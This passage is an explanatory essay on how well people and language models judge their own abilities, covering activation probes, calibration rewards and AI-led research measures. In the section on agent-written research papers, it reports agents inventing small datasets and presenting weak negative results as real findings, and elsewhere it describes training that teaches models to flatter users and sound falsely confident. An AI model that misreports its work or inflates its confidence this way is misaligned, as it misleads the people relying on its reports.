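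Score = *w*₁ × first activation + *w*₂ × second activation + … + a constant

Researchers choose the weights *w* so that the score is high before right answers and low before wrong ones, then test the formula on new questions.

In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues read a model's activations after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. A probe fitted on trivia questions also predicted whether the model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a similar probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on prompt length.

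The probe can predict success better than length does without having found self-knowledge, because the activations also contain information about the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that in its tests, surface features of the text predicted success across different questions about as well as the activations did. The activations still contained some information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

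Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the swap test to probes by trying to predict each model's success from its own activations and from those of other models reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations had no clear advantage. But two models matched on whether they got a question right about 75% to 80% of the time, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

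The researchers therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did. In mathematics they still had no advantage. This selection puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign of that model's success now coincides with the first model's failure. But the same selection gave a model's own activations no advantage in mathematics, so their advantage on factual questions is probably partly real. It makes sense that two models would store different facts, and that each would contain some trace of whether it had found one.

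### How a signal can miss the report

A blood test can show that someone's sugar is low before she feels anything. A model's activations can likewise contain information that its answers don't express. Suppose that only two activations, *a* and *b*, matter when a model answers four questions:

| *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | *a* + *b* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Right |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Right |
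| 3 | 7 | −4 | 10 | Wrong |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 8 | Wrong |

A probe that computes *a* − *b* perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. But if the model's stated confidence depends on *a* + *b*, it will be just as high for the wrong answers as for the right ones. The researchers found *a* − *b* because they knew which answers were right. The model would learn to base its stated confidence on *a* − *b* only if something in its training had rewarded it for doing so.

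In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what the open model OLMo 3 32B could report and what could be read from its activations. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one. Early in training, the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same rate as guessing, while a probe fitted on 288 examples found the right sentence 98.3% of the time. By the end of its main training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, so it had learned to report a signal that had been there much earlier.

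Even then, its success depended on which layer the researchers disturbed. When they chose a slightly later one, the same finished model found the sentence only 37.7% of the time. Finding an altered sentence is also very different from assessing a skill. The researchers made the disturbance four times as large as a typical activation, and the weaker signal from a half-remembered fact may be much harder to report.

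A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds. Rubin and colleagues could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. For now, anyone who wants the information that stated confidence leaves out has to read the model's activations, which users of most commercial models can't access.

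## How training rewards shape a model's stated confidence

A model's stated confidence will draw on the information in its activations only if training rewards it for doing so. Training is a model's main source of feedback. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scored well. If confident answers score better than accurate ones, training will inflate the model's confidence, much as guests' compliments can inflate a cook's.

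### Honest probabilities, inflated statements

In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the piece that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best by giving each possible piece its true probability.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to explain why models are often well calibrated at the end of this stage. It reprints a graph from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, a model OpenAI has since replaced. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its success rates closely after the first stage and less closely after later training.

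But those were the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D. A model that predicts text well can still be far less accurate when it states its own chances of being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had completed only the first stage of training, to answer questions and state its confidence. It got about 40% right. Its calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and the success rate among answers given with similar confidence, was 0.53, which suggests it claimed about 93% confidence on average.

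The first stage also leaves gaps in what a model knows. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if it has read it. Kalai and colleagues estimate the size of such gaps from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, unless it admits that it doesn't know them. Like the couple's two lists of hazards, this method can be used to estimate how much is missing, but not to identify what is missing.

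The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### When guessing never loses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the tests that developers care about reward it. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that the model's best guess is right:

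Expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing can't lower the expected score, and it raises it whenever the guess could be right. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guesser scores 64 points and the abstainer 60, even though the guesser gave 36 false answers.

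A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points:

Expected score for answering = *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. The guesser now scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, and the other model still scores 60.

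Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the instructions for each question, how confident it should be before answering. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Stating the threshold also lets evaluators test self-assessment without asking the model for a number. As the threshold rises, a model that can judge its chances should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right.

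The researchers checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false claims. This is good evidence that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing the tests cause. To find that out, someone would have to train similar models under different marking schemes and compare them.

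The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model could give its best guess, add that it was only 10% sure, and score the same as if it had claimed to be certain. This marking rewards neither inflated nor accurate confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They gave the model a point for each right answer, regardless of its confidence. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When they then asked for its confidence, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores, because it would be wrong 37% of the time and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

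### Raters who cannot check

Developers also train models on human preferences, usually in three steps.

1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people will pick.
3. The first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that this process rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. That should depend on what raters like and how often they can check the facts. Suppose a rater sees the same answer worded once with confidence and once with a hedge. If she checks it, she picks the confident version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. If she doesn't check, she picks the confident version 70% of the time. Let *k* be the share of answers she checks and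 *p* the share that are right:

Chance that the confident version wins = *k* × *p* + (1 − *k*) × 0.7

If a rater checks half the answers, she prefers the confident version most of the time only when more than 30% of the answers are right. If she checks one in five, she prefers it 56% of the time even when every answer is wrong, so training would teach the model to sound confident about everything. Raters who couldn't have answered a question themselves will often be unable to check the answer, so they may reward false confidence most on hard questions, where the model has the most reason for doubt.

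Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their choices would learn to side with the user, and its stated confidence would depend partly on what the user already believed. This can happen even when raters aren't being polite or evasive, because they can sincerely prefer the worse answer.

The evidence on preference training is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite research, including a 2025 paper by Leng and colleagues, in which models that started out well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning. But they also cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on human preferences were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their underlying probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some kinds of false claim, such as conspiracy theories. These findings are compatible, because training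 could distort a model's probabilities, as the GPT-4 graph suggests, while improving its stated confidence. They don't show how much of the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in every model they tested comes from raters' tastes.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. Damani and colleagues gave Qwen one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*:

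Expected reward = *p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

= *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term subtracts nothing when the model states its true probability, so stating it earns the most reward. The remaining reward, *p*², is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so giving a worse answer would lower the reward.

Without the point for correctness, a model that was 60% sure of its best answer would lose 0.24 on average even if it stated its confidence honestly. It could avoid any loss by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward only calibration encourage this. With the point included, the honest 60% answer earns 0.36 on average and the obviously wrong answer earns nothing.

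The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
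|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar questions** | | | |
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for accurate confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Other question sets** | | | |
| Before this training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for accurate confidence too | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

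On similar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced the model's accuracy. On the other sets, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, but it was often too high or too low. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

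Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect. When the researchers asked the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. This fits Carter and Dunning's view that effort is a poor substitute for missing information, since the reward gave the model information about how often it was wrong that it didn't get from reflection.

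The researchers also trained a separate model to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for being right. On similar questions, this judge's calibration error was 0.07, nearly as low as that of the model trained to judge itself. On the other sets, its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the self-judging model. But the two judged different models' answers, so this is weak evidence that self-assessment has an advantage. All the results come from one small model, and the method may work better or worse on the much larger models most people use.

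### Solve it or hand it over

Damani's model stated its confidence after answering. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, studied whether training can make a model better at judging, before it tries, if it can solve a problem. They first tested models without special training, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Each model received 490 mathematics questions, from school arithmetic to national competition problems, and decided whether to solve each one itself or hand it to a more powerful model. In a separate test, it attempted all of them.

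Every model chose to solve more questions than it got right, which does not by itself show overconfidence. A well-calibrated model with a 70% chance on every question could reasonably choose to solve all of them, and it would get 30% wrong. The study's coding results are harder to explain this way. Two small Qwen3 models chose to attempt nearly all of the hardest problems but solved only 8% and 17% of them.

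Yang and colleagues then trained six models. To find out what each could do, they had it attempt every training question five times. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three did, because guessing works more often there. They compared two main ways of teaching a model to predict these labels:

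- In supervised training, the model learned to copy the correct decision, sometimes with a written explanation that it or a larger model had supplied.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own analysis and decision, gaining a point if the decision matched the label and losing one if it didn't.

The table shows the results in mathematics. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the model identifies questions it can solve and questions it can't. "Ability kept" is the model's accuracy after training as a percentage of its accuracy before.

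| | Score before | Score after copying decisions | Ability kept | Score after reinforcement | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

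Four of the models lost most of their ability when they were trained to copy bare decisions. In science, one of them got steadily better at predicting which questions it could have solved before training, while losing the ability to solve them. Its self-assessment was therefore accurate about its earlier ability but not its current one. People rarely face this problem, since learning to judge a skill doesn't usually make them lose it.

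Adding written explanations did much less damage, and gentler kinds of supervised training often did almost none. But in further tests on the two smallest Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning still produced better self-assessment than any of them, so preserving ability wasn't its only advantage. Its lead was smaller in science, and copying decisions with explanations did slightly better for the 14B model.

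A model can attempt about the right number of questions and still choose poorly which ones to attempt. After learning from a larger model's explanations, Qwen3 4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were right, so it would have done better by attempting every question. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

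The labels set a lenient standard, counting a problem as solvable if the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of meeting that standard is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Training on these labels therefore teaches a model to accept mathematics problems that it will usually get wrong if it tries only once. The model learns the meaning of "can solve" that its trainers build into the reward, which may differ from what a user means.

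Even so, the model's decisions about which questions to hand over were useful. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 1.7B handed 96 of the 490 mathematics questions to a much larger model, which raised the combined accuracy from 60% to 73%. Handing over 96 questions at random would have raised it to only 65%.

### From mathematics to code

A model could learn to hand over competition problems and answer school arithmetic without learning much about itself. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source, so the number handed over from each source stayed the same. Shuffling lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 0.80 to 0.70. The score before training was 0.51, so about two thirds of the gain could have come from knowing how often to hand over each kind of problem, while the rest required judging individual questions.

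The researchers also tested two models on subjects that their self-assessment training hadn't covered. The coding test had 722 Python problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3 1.7B, before and after | Qwen3 4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Mathematics | 0.53, 0.79 | 0.51, 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.46, 0.63 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.57 |
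| Science | Coding | 0.36, 0.58 | 0.41, 0.63 |

Most of the gains carried over, but the weakest result may not reflect better judgment. Qwen3 4B scored 0.51 in science after training on mathematics, and handing over about the right number of science questions at random scores 0.50. The coding results are more convincing because the trained models attempted at least 95% of the easy problems but only 11% to 33% of the hard ones, and scored well above what the same decisions would score if shuffled at random.

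To test whether the models had learned about their own abilities or only about problem difficulty, Yang and colleagues compared their decisions with the results of OLMoE, a model from another developer. Each Qwen model's decisions followed its own success rate on the coding problems more closely than OLMoE's. The decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that handed over the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE failed most often. This suggests some knowledge specific to the model, although a model very similar to Qwen might have predicted Qwen's successes just as well.

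Both research groups improved self-assessment by giving models information about their own results that ordinary training leaves out. More information would not correct a model that deliberately misreported its ability, because it would already have accurate information.

A model can also gauge its ability without special training by answering the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. Yang and colleagues tested this with five answers per question from Qwen3 4B without that training. In mathematics, agreement scored 0.78, almost as high as the trained model's 0.80. In science it scored 0.75, well above the trained model's 0.64. This check would have caught the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai, but it takes five attempts at every question and misses mistakes the model makes every time.

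## When a claim about one's own skill deserves trust

Someone who hears "I'm good at this" can seldom make the speaker attempt the same task five times. But he can ask how she would have found out if she were wrong. Each obstacle to accurate self-assessment suggests something to check:

1. Do the speaker and the listener mean the same thing by "good"?
2. Could someone without the skill see that it had failed?
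3. Does anything show the speaker what she missed?
4. Does she see the results of all her attempts, soon enough to connect each result with what she did?
5. Has anyone compared her past confidence with what happened?

If the answer to the first four questions is yes, she could have learned how good she is, but she may not have. Tournament chess players get excellent feedback, and most still overrate themselves. A scored record of her past claims is better evidence, because it measures how accurate they were, whatever caused the errors. A farmer who predicts rain from an ache in his knee may not know why it works, but if it rained on 80 of the 100 days when he was 80% sure, his neighbours should trust his forecasts.

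### A headache, a deadline and a research paper

High blood pressure has no reliable symptoms. Yet in a 1985 study by Meyer and colleagues that Dunning describes, 92% of patients being treated for it claimed they could tell when their blood pressure was high. They tended to take their medicine only when they thought it was treating the symptoms they had noticed.

Suppose one of these patients judges her blood pressure by her headaches. The standard is clear, and anyone can read a blood pressure cuff, but she uses hers only when her head hurts. She counts a high reading as a success and never learns how often her pressure is high when she feels well. Her claim deserves almost no trust, though she could easily test it by taking a reading at the same time every day for a month and writing down a guess before each one. A doctor could have told her this, but over 60% of the patients asked the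 interviewer not to tell their doctor what they believed.

A programmer who promises new software in ten weeks gets better feedback. Anyone can see whether he is late, and the steps he forgot to plan for turn up as he works. But he can meet the deadline by leaving features out, so he and his manager have to agree beforehand on what "finished" means. And unless somebody keeps a list of his promises, he can blame each delay on bad luck.

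Research is harder to judge than either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent, a program that let Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 plan and run experiments without human help. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

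The agents did all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them invented, and presented negative results as real findings when their tests were too weak to support them. Someone outside the field could easily have missed these faults. Even experts don't fully share a standard. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

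The agents had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts, and in dozens of rounds of revision these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, and they stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

These reviews look like accurate self-assessment that the agents failed to use, as people often fail to use feedback, but they could also come from a reviewer that rejects every paper, good or bad. To check whether the reviewer can tell the difference, someone would have to give it the original researchers' papers and see whether it rates them higher.

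The human grades have weaknesses too. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a tiny sample, although a run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

### How far to discount a self-rating

Often the listener has nothing to go on but the claim. Suppose a job applicant rates herself two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people rate themselves. If self-ratings and skill both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, then, measuring both in standard deviations from the average:

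Expected skill = *r* × self-rating

Remaining standard deviation = √(1 − *r*²)

Suppose someone rates her own skill two standard deviations above average. With the average correlation of .29 between self-ratings and actual skill, her expected skill is .29 × 2 = 0.58 standard deviations above average, near the 72nd percentile. Her rating removes little of the uncertainty, since it reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.96. There is a 27% chance that she is below average and only about a 7% chance that she is at least as good as she says.

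How much to discount a person's claim about their own skill should depend on the skill. The table uses correlations from Mabe and West for management and athletics, and from Zell and Krizan for languages.

| Skill she claims | Correlation | Expected skill | Chance she is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing people | .04 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Average of all skills | .29 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Athletics | .47 | 0.94 | 14% |
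| A foreign language | .63 | 1.26 | 5% |

If an applicant for a management job and an applicant for a translation job are equally confident in their skills, an interviewer should therefore give much more weight to the translator's confidence. These figures may even overstate how accurate applicants' claims are, since they come mostly from research in which people had less to gain by exaggerating than job applicants do.

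The formula also applies to people who underrate themselves. Someone who rates herself two standard deviations below average is probably only 0.58 below, so a teacher who believes her will expect too little of her.

### Why adding 30% helps some people and not others

Dunning reports that Microsoft automatically added 30% to its developers' estimates of how long a piece of software would take, or 50% if the work involved a new operating system.

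Suppose two developers each estimate ten days for each of four jobs, and the company adds 30%, making 13.

| | Days the four jobs took | Average | Errors after adding 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12, 13, 13, 14 | 13 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Ben | 6, 9, 13, 24 | 13 | 7, 4, 0, 11 |

Anna and Ben were both 30% too optimistic on average, and the correction removes that bias completely. Anna's estimates are now nearly perfect. Ben's are still useless for planning any single job. He said "ten days" for four jobs, including one that took six days and one that took 24, and any correction to that number changes all four estimates equally.

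Similarly, a colleague can learn to treat an overconfident doctor's 90% confidence as 50%, but he still won't know which patients to call back without new information about them.

Microsoft's larger allowance for a new operating system added some information because it separated one kind of job from another using a fact that didn't depend on the developer's judgment. A company could also sort jobs by size or by how many teams have to cooperate.

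Dunning gives no figures on whether Microsoft met more deadlines because of this rule. A developer who knows about the rule can also cancel its effect by estimating 7.7 days when he wants ten on the schedule.

### Remedies that add information and remedies that add effort

Dunning advises people to stop imagining how a plan will unfold and look at how often they, or others like them, have succeeded at something similar. He and Nicholas Epley had asked students whether they would buy a flower in a charity drive. In one class, 83% said they would, and the class guessed that 55% of their fellow students would. Only 43% did. If the students had applied their guess about others to themselves, they would have overestimated by 12 points instead of 40. In another class, 90% said they would vote, the class expected 75% of their peers to, and 69% did.

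A base rate like this gives everyone the same forecast, so it can't show which students will buy a flower. Epley and Dunning (2006) later concluded that self-knowledge makes predictions more biased but better at distinguishing who will do something from who won't. Someone predicting her own behaviour would therefore do well to start from what people like her usually do and adjust for what she knows about herself, much as the discounting formula adjusts the average part of the way towards the self-rating.

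Asking other people can also help, though any one of them may be no more accurate than the person who asks. Dunning tells his students that if two people independently give them the same criticism, they should at least consider that it might be true. Suppose one person in ten interrupts too much in meetings. A colleague asked for criticism has a 40% chance of mentioning this if it is true and a 10% chance if it isn't. If one colleague mentions it, the chance that the person interrupts too much rises from 10% to 31%. If a second colleague does too, the chance rises to 64%. The second comment adds little if the two colleagues have already discussed the person with each other.

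Practice helps when it includes a scored record, as it did for the volunteers Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained. The trainee doctors got feedback on individual diagnoses but no such record, and they did not reliably improve.

Self-assessment improved little, if at all, when researchers offered students money for accurate estimates, made them defend their answers, or asked a language model to reflect first. These methods encourage more honesty or effort, but they don't provide missing information.

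Seeing their own performance doesn't always help people judge it. Medical students graded themselves no more accurately after watching themselves on video. Kruger and Dunning had much more success with a lesson in solving card puzzles, but it worked by teaching people the skill they were judging, and few skills can be taught in ten minutes.

### Which human gaps models share

| What accurate self-assessment needs | Where people fall short | What happens with language models | Does the gap carry over? |
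|---|---|---|---|
| Skill to recognise errors | Weak students mark answers less accurately | A copy of a model can approve a faulty repair because it makes the same assumption | Yes, unless a program can test the answer |
| Knowledge of what was missed | Word-game players thought they had missed 18 words and had missed 154 | A model can't list an approach it never considered, and copies tend to miss the same things | Yes |
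| A definite standard | Each driver has his own idea of good driving | A model can learn that "can solve" means one success in five attempts | Yes, but trainers can choose a better standard |
| Knowledge of others | People know more about themselves than about others | A new model has read a lot about people and earlier models, and almost nothing about itself | Reversed |
| Complete and prompt results | A manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done | Training can score every answer, but in use a model usually loses its results when the conversation ends | Yes in use, less in training |
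| Candid criticism | Friends keep quiet and managers soften appraisals | Raters may reward confident answers that they can't check | Yes, without the politeness |
| Willingness to use results | Chess players think their rating is too low | Models stay too confident after repeated failures in the same conversation | Apparently, though the cause may differ |

The row on knowledge of others is the least certain, because nobody has tested whether models rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones, as people do. If a model mostly repeats what it has read about older and weaker systems, it could underrate itself on tasks that models have only recently become able to do. In the tests of coding ability, models were overconfident instead, so other influences must be stronger there.

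A model's claims are also easier to check than a person's. Unlike a programmer, a model in a new conversation doesn't remember a bug it has already fixed, so researchers can give it the same bug a hundred times with a tool and a hundred times without. They can also test it on 400 different tasks in an afternoon and measure its success rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Someone playing one game a week would need nearly eight years to collect 400 results.

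An AI model's track record describes only the version that produced it. A surgeon's results last year are good evidence about her results this year, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may succeed and fail on different tasks. The old record still gives a reasonable first guess about the new version, and researchers can then repeat the tests, which takes little effort if a program marks the answers.

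A model's claim that it can do original research is much harder to keep up to date than a claim that it can fix bugs. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment covered only two papers because grading took days of work by people who had spent months on the same question. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but each new model will require new unpublished papers and willing experts.

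### When a developer's own models do the rating

A company can also report on its model's abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

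The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at AL5. Its own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records.

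The levels have definitions, but the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on what counts as "most" of a task and "close" direction. The scale also measures who did the work, not how well they did it. The NeurIPS authors rejected papers by agents that had worked from a research question with hardly any human help, and a rater might well have counted those projects as AI-led.

The records may omit some of the human contribution. An agent's work usually leaves a written trace, but a researcher may decide not to pursue an idea and never write that down. A person or model rating the work from the records alone would then overstate Claude's share. A model may also share the assumptions of the model it is rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard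 method.

Such errors could matter a great deal. Let *s* be the share of work that Claude truly leads and *f* the share of the remaining work that the raters wrongly count as led. If they miss none of the work it leads:

Reported share = *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

If the reported share is 26%, the true share would be about 18% with an *f* of 10%, and 7.5% with an *f* of 20%. But *f* must have been below 1% in February, because the raters counted less than 1% of that month's work as led. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a constant error can't explain the rise. The error could still have grown, because more of the work may have moved close to the line between the two levels. By August, more than 90% of it was at AL3 or above. Readers can therefore be more confident that Claude's share rose sharply than that it reached 26%.

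Asking the staff instead would not settle the matter. Anthropic's February risk report drew on a survey of how its models were being used, and METR (2026) judged the results weak evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size and the wording, and pointed out that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A better check would be to record what people do on a random sample of tasks and how long they spend, then compare this with the models' ratings.

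Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. METR has already done a separate review, which Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. It thought much of the increase came from help from AI. This fits a rise in Claude's contribution but can't confirm the 26%, because a model could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the rate of progress.

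Outside reviewers don't always agree with a company's assessment of its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help others speed up too. The review still deserves more trust than Anthropic's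 word alone because METR takes no payment for such work, though it depends on AI companies for access.

### Doubting one's own doubts

An old-fashioned sceptical objection to all this advice is that if people judge themselves badly, they presumably also misjudge how badly they do it.

1. A woman learns that self-assessments are unreliable, so she decides to discount her own.
2. To choose the discount, she has to judge how good she is at judging herself.
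3. That is another self-assessment, so she should discount it too.
4. The same applies to her second discount, and she never reaches a figure she can trust.

People can get this kind of judgment wrong. Buehler and colleagues asked students for a date by which they were 99% certain to finish a project, which invited them to allow for their own optimism. Only 45% finished by that date. Dunning also notes that people tend to think they are better than most at making unbiased estimates of themselves. As a result, a person told to discount her self-rating may think the advice applies to other people but not to her.

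But she can choose the discount without looking inward, because the correlation of .29 comes from other people's results and doesn't depend on her opinion of her own insight. Similarly, the patient with the headaches can trust a cuff without trusting her own sense of her blood pressure. The cuff may be slightly wrong, but it only has to be more accurate than she is.

Uncertainty about how much to discount a self-rating doesn't make the rating worthless. Suppose the woman thinks the correlation between self-ratings and actual skill is equally likely to be .09 or .49. If she rates herself two standard deviations above average, her expected skill is 0.18 standard deviations above average in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The average is 0.58, the same as she would get from a correlation of .29. Her doubt about the correlation increases the standard deviation around that estimate only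 from 0.96 to 1.02.

She can also have good reason to doubt herself without knowing what she got wrong. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Knowing Our Limits* (2019) that learning how much relevant evidence we haven't seen can be a reason to be less confident, even if we have no idea what that evidence would show. The couple who compared their lists of household hazards were in this position.

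Someone who uses a group's figures to check her own estimate still has to decide which group to use. An experienced programmer may insist that the average delay for programmers doesn't apply to him. Microsoft avoided this argument by adding 30% without asking each developer whether he was an optimist. A person working alone can do something similar by choosing the comparison group before she makes her estimate, when she doesn't yet know which choice would flatter her.

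It is hard to know how far to trust a claim about one's own skill when nobody has an outside measure of it. A young scientist who believes she has a gift for choosing important problems may wait twenty years to find out which ones mattered, and she will never see what would have come of the problems she turned down. She has good reason to be less sure of her gift, but she has no record she could use to work out how much less sure to be.
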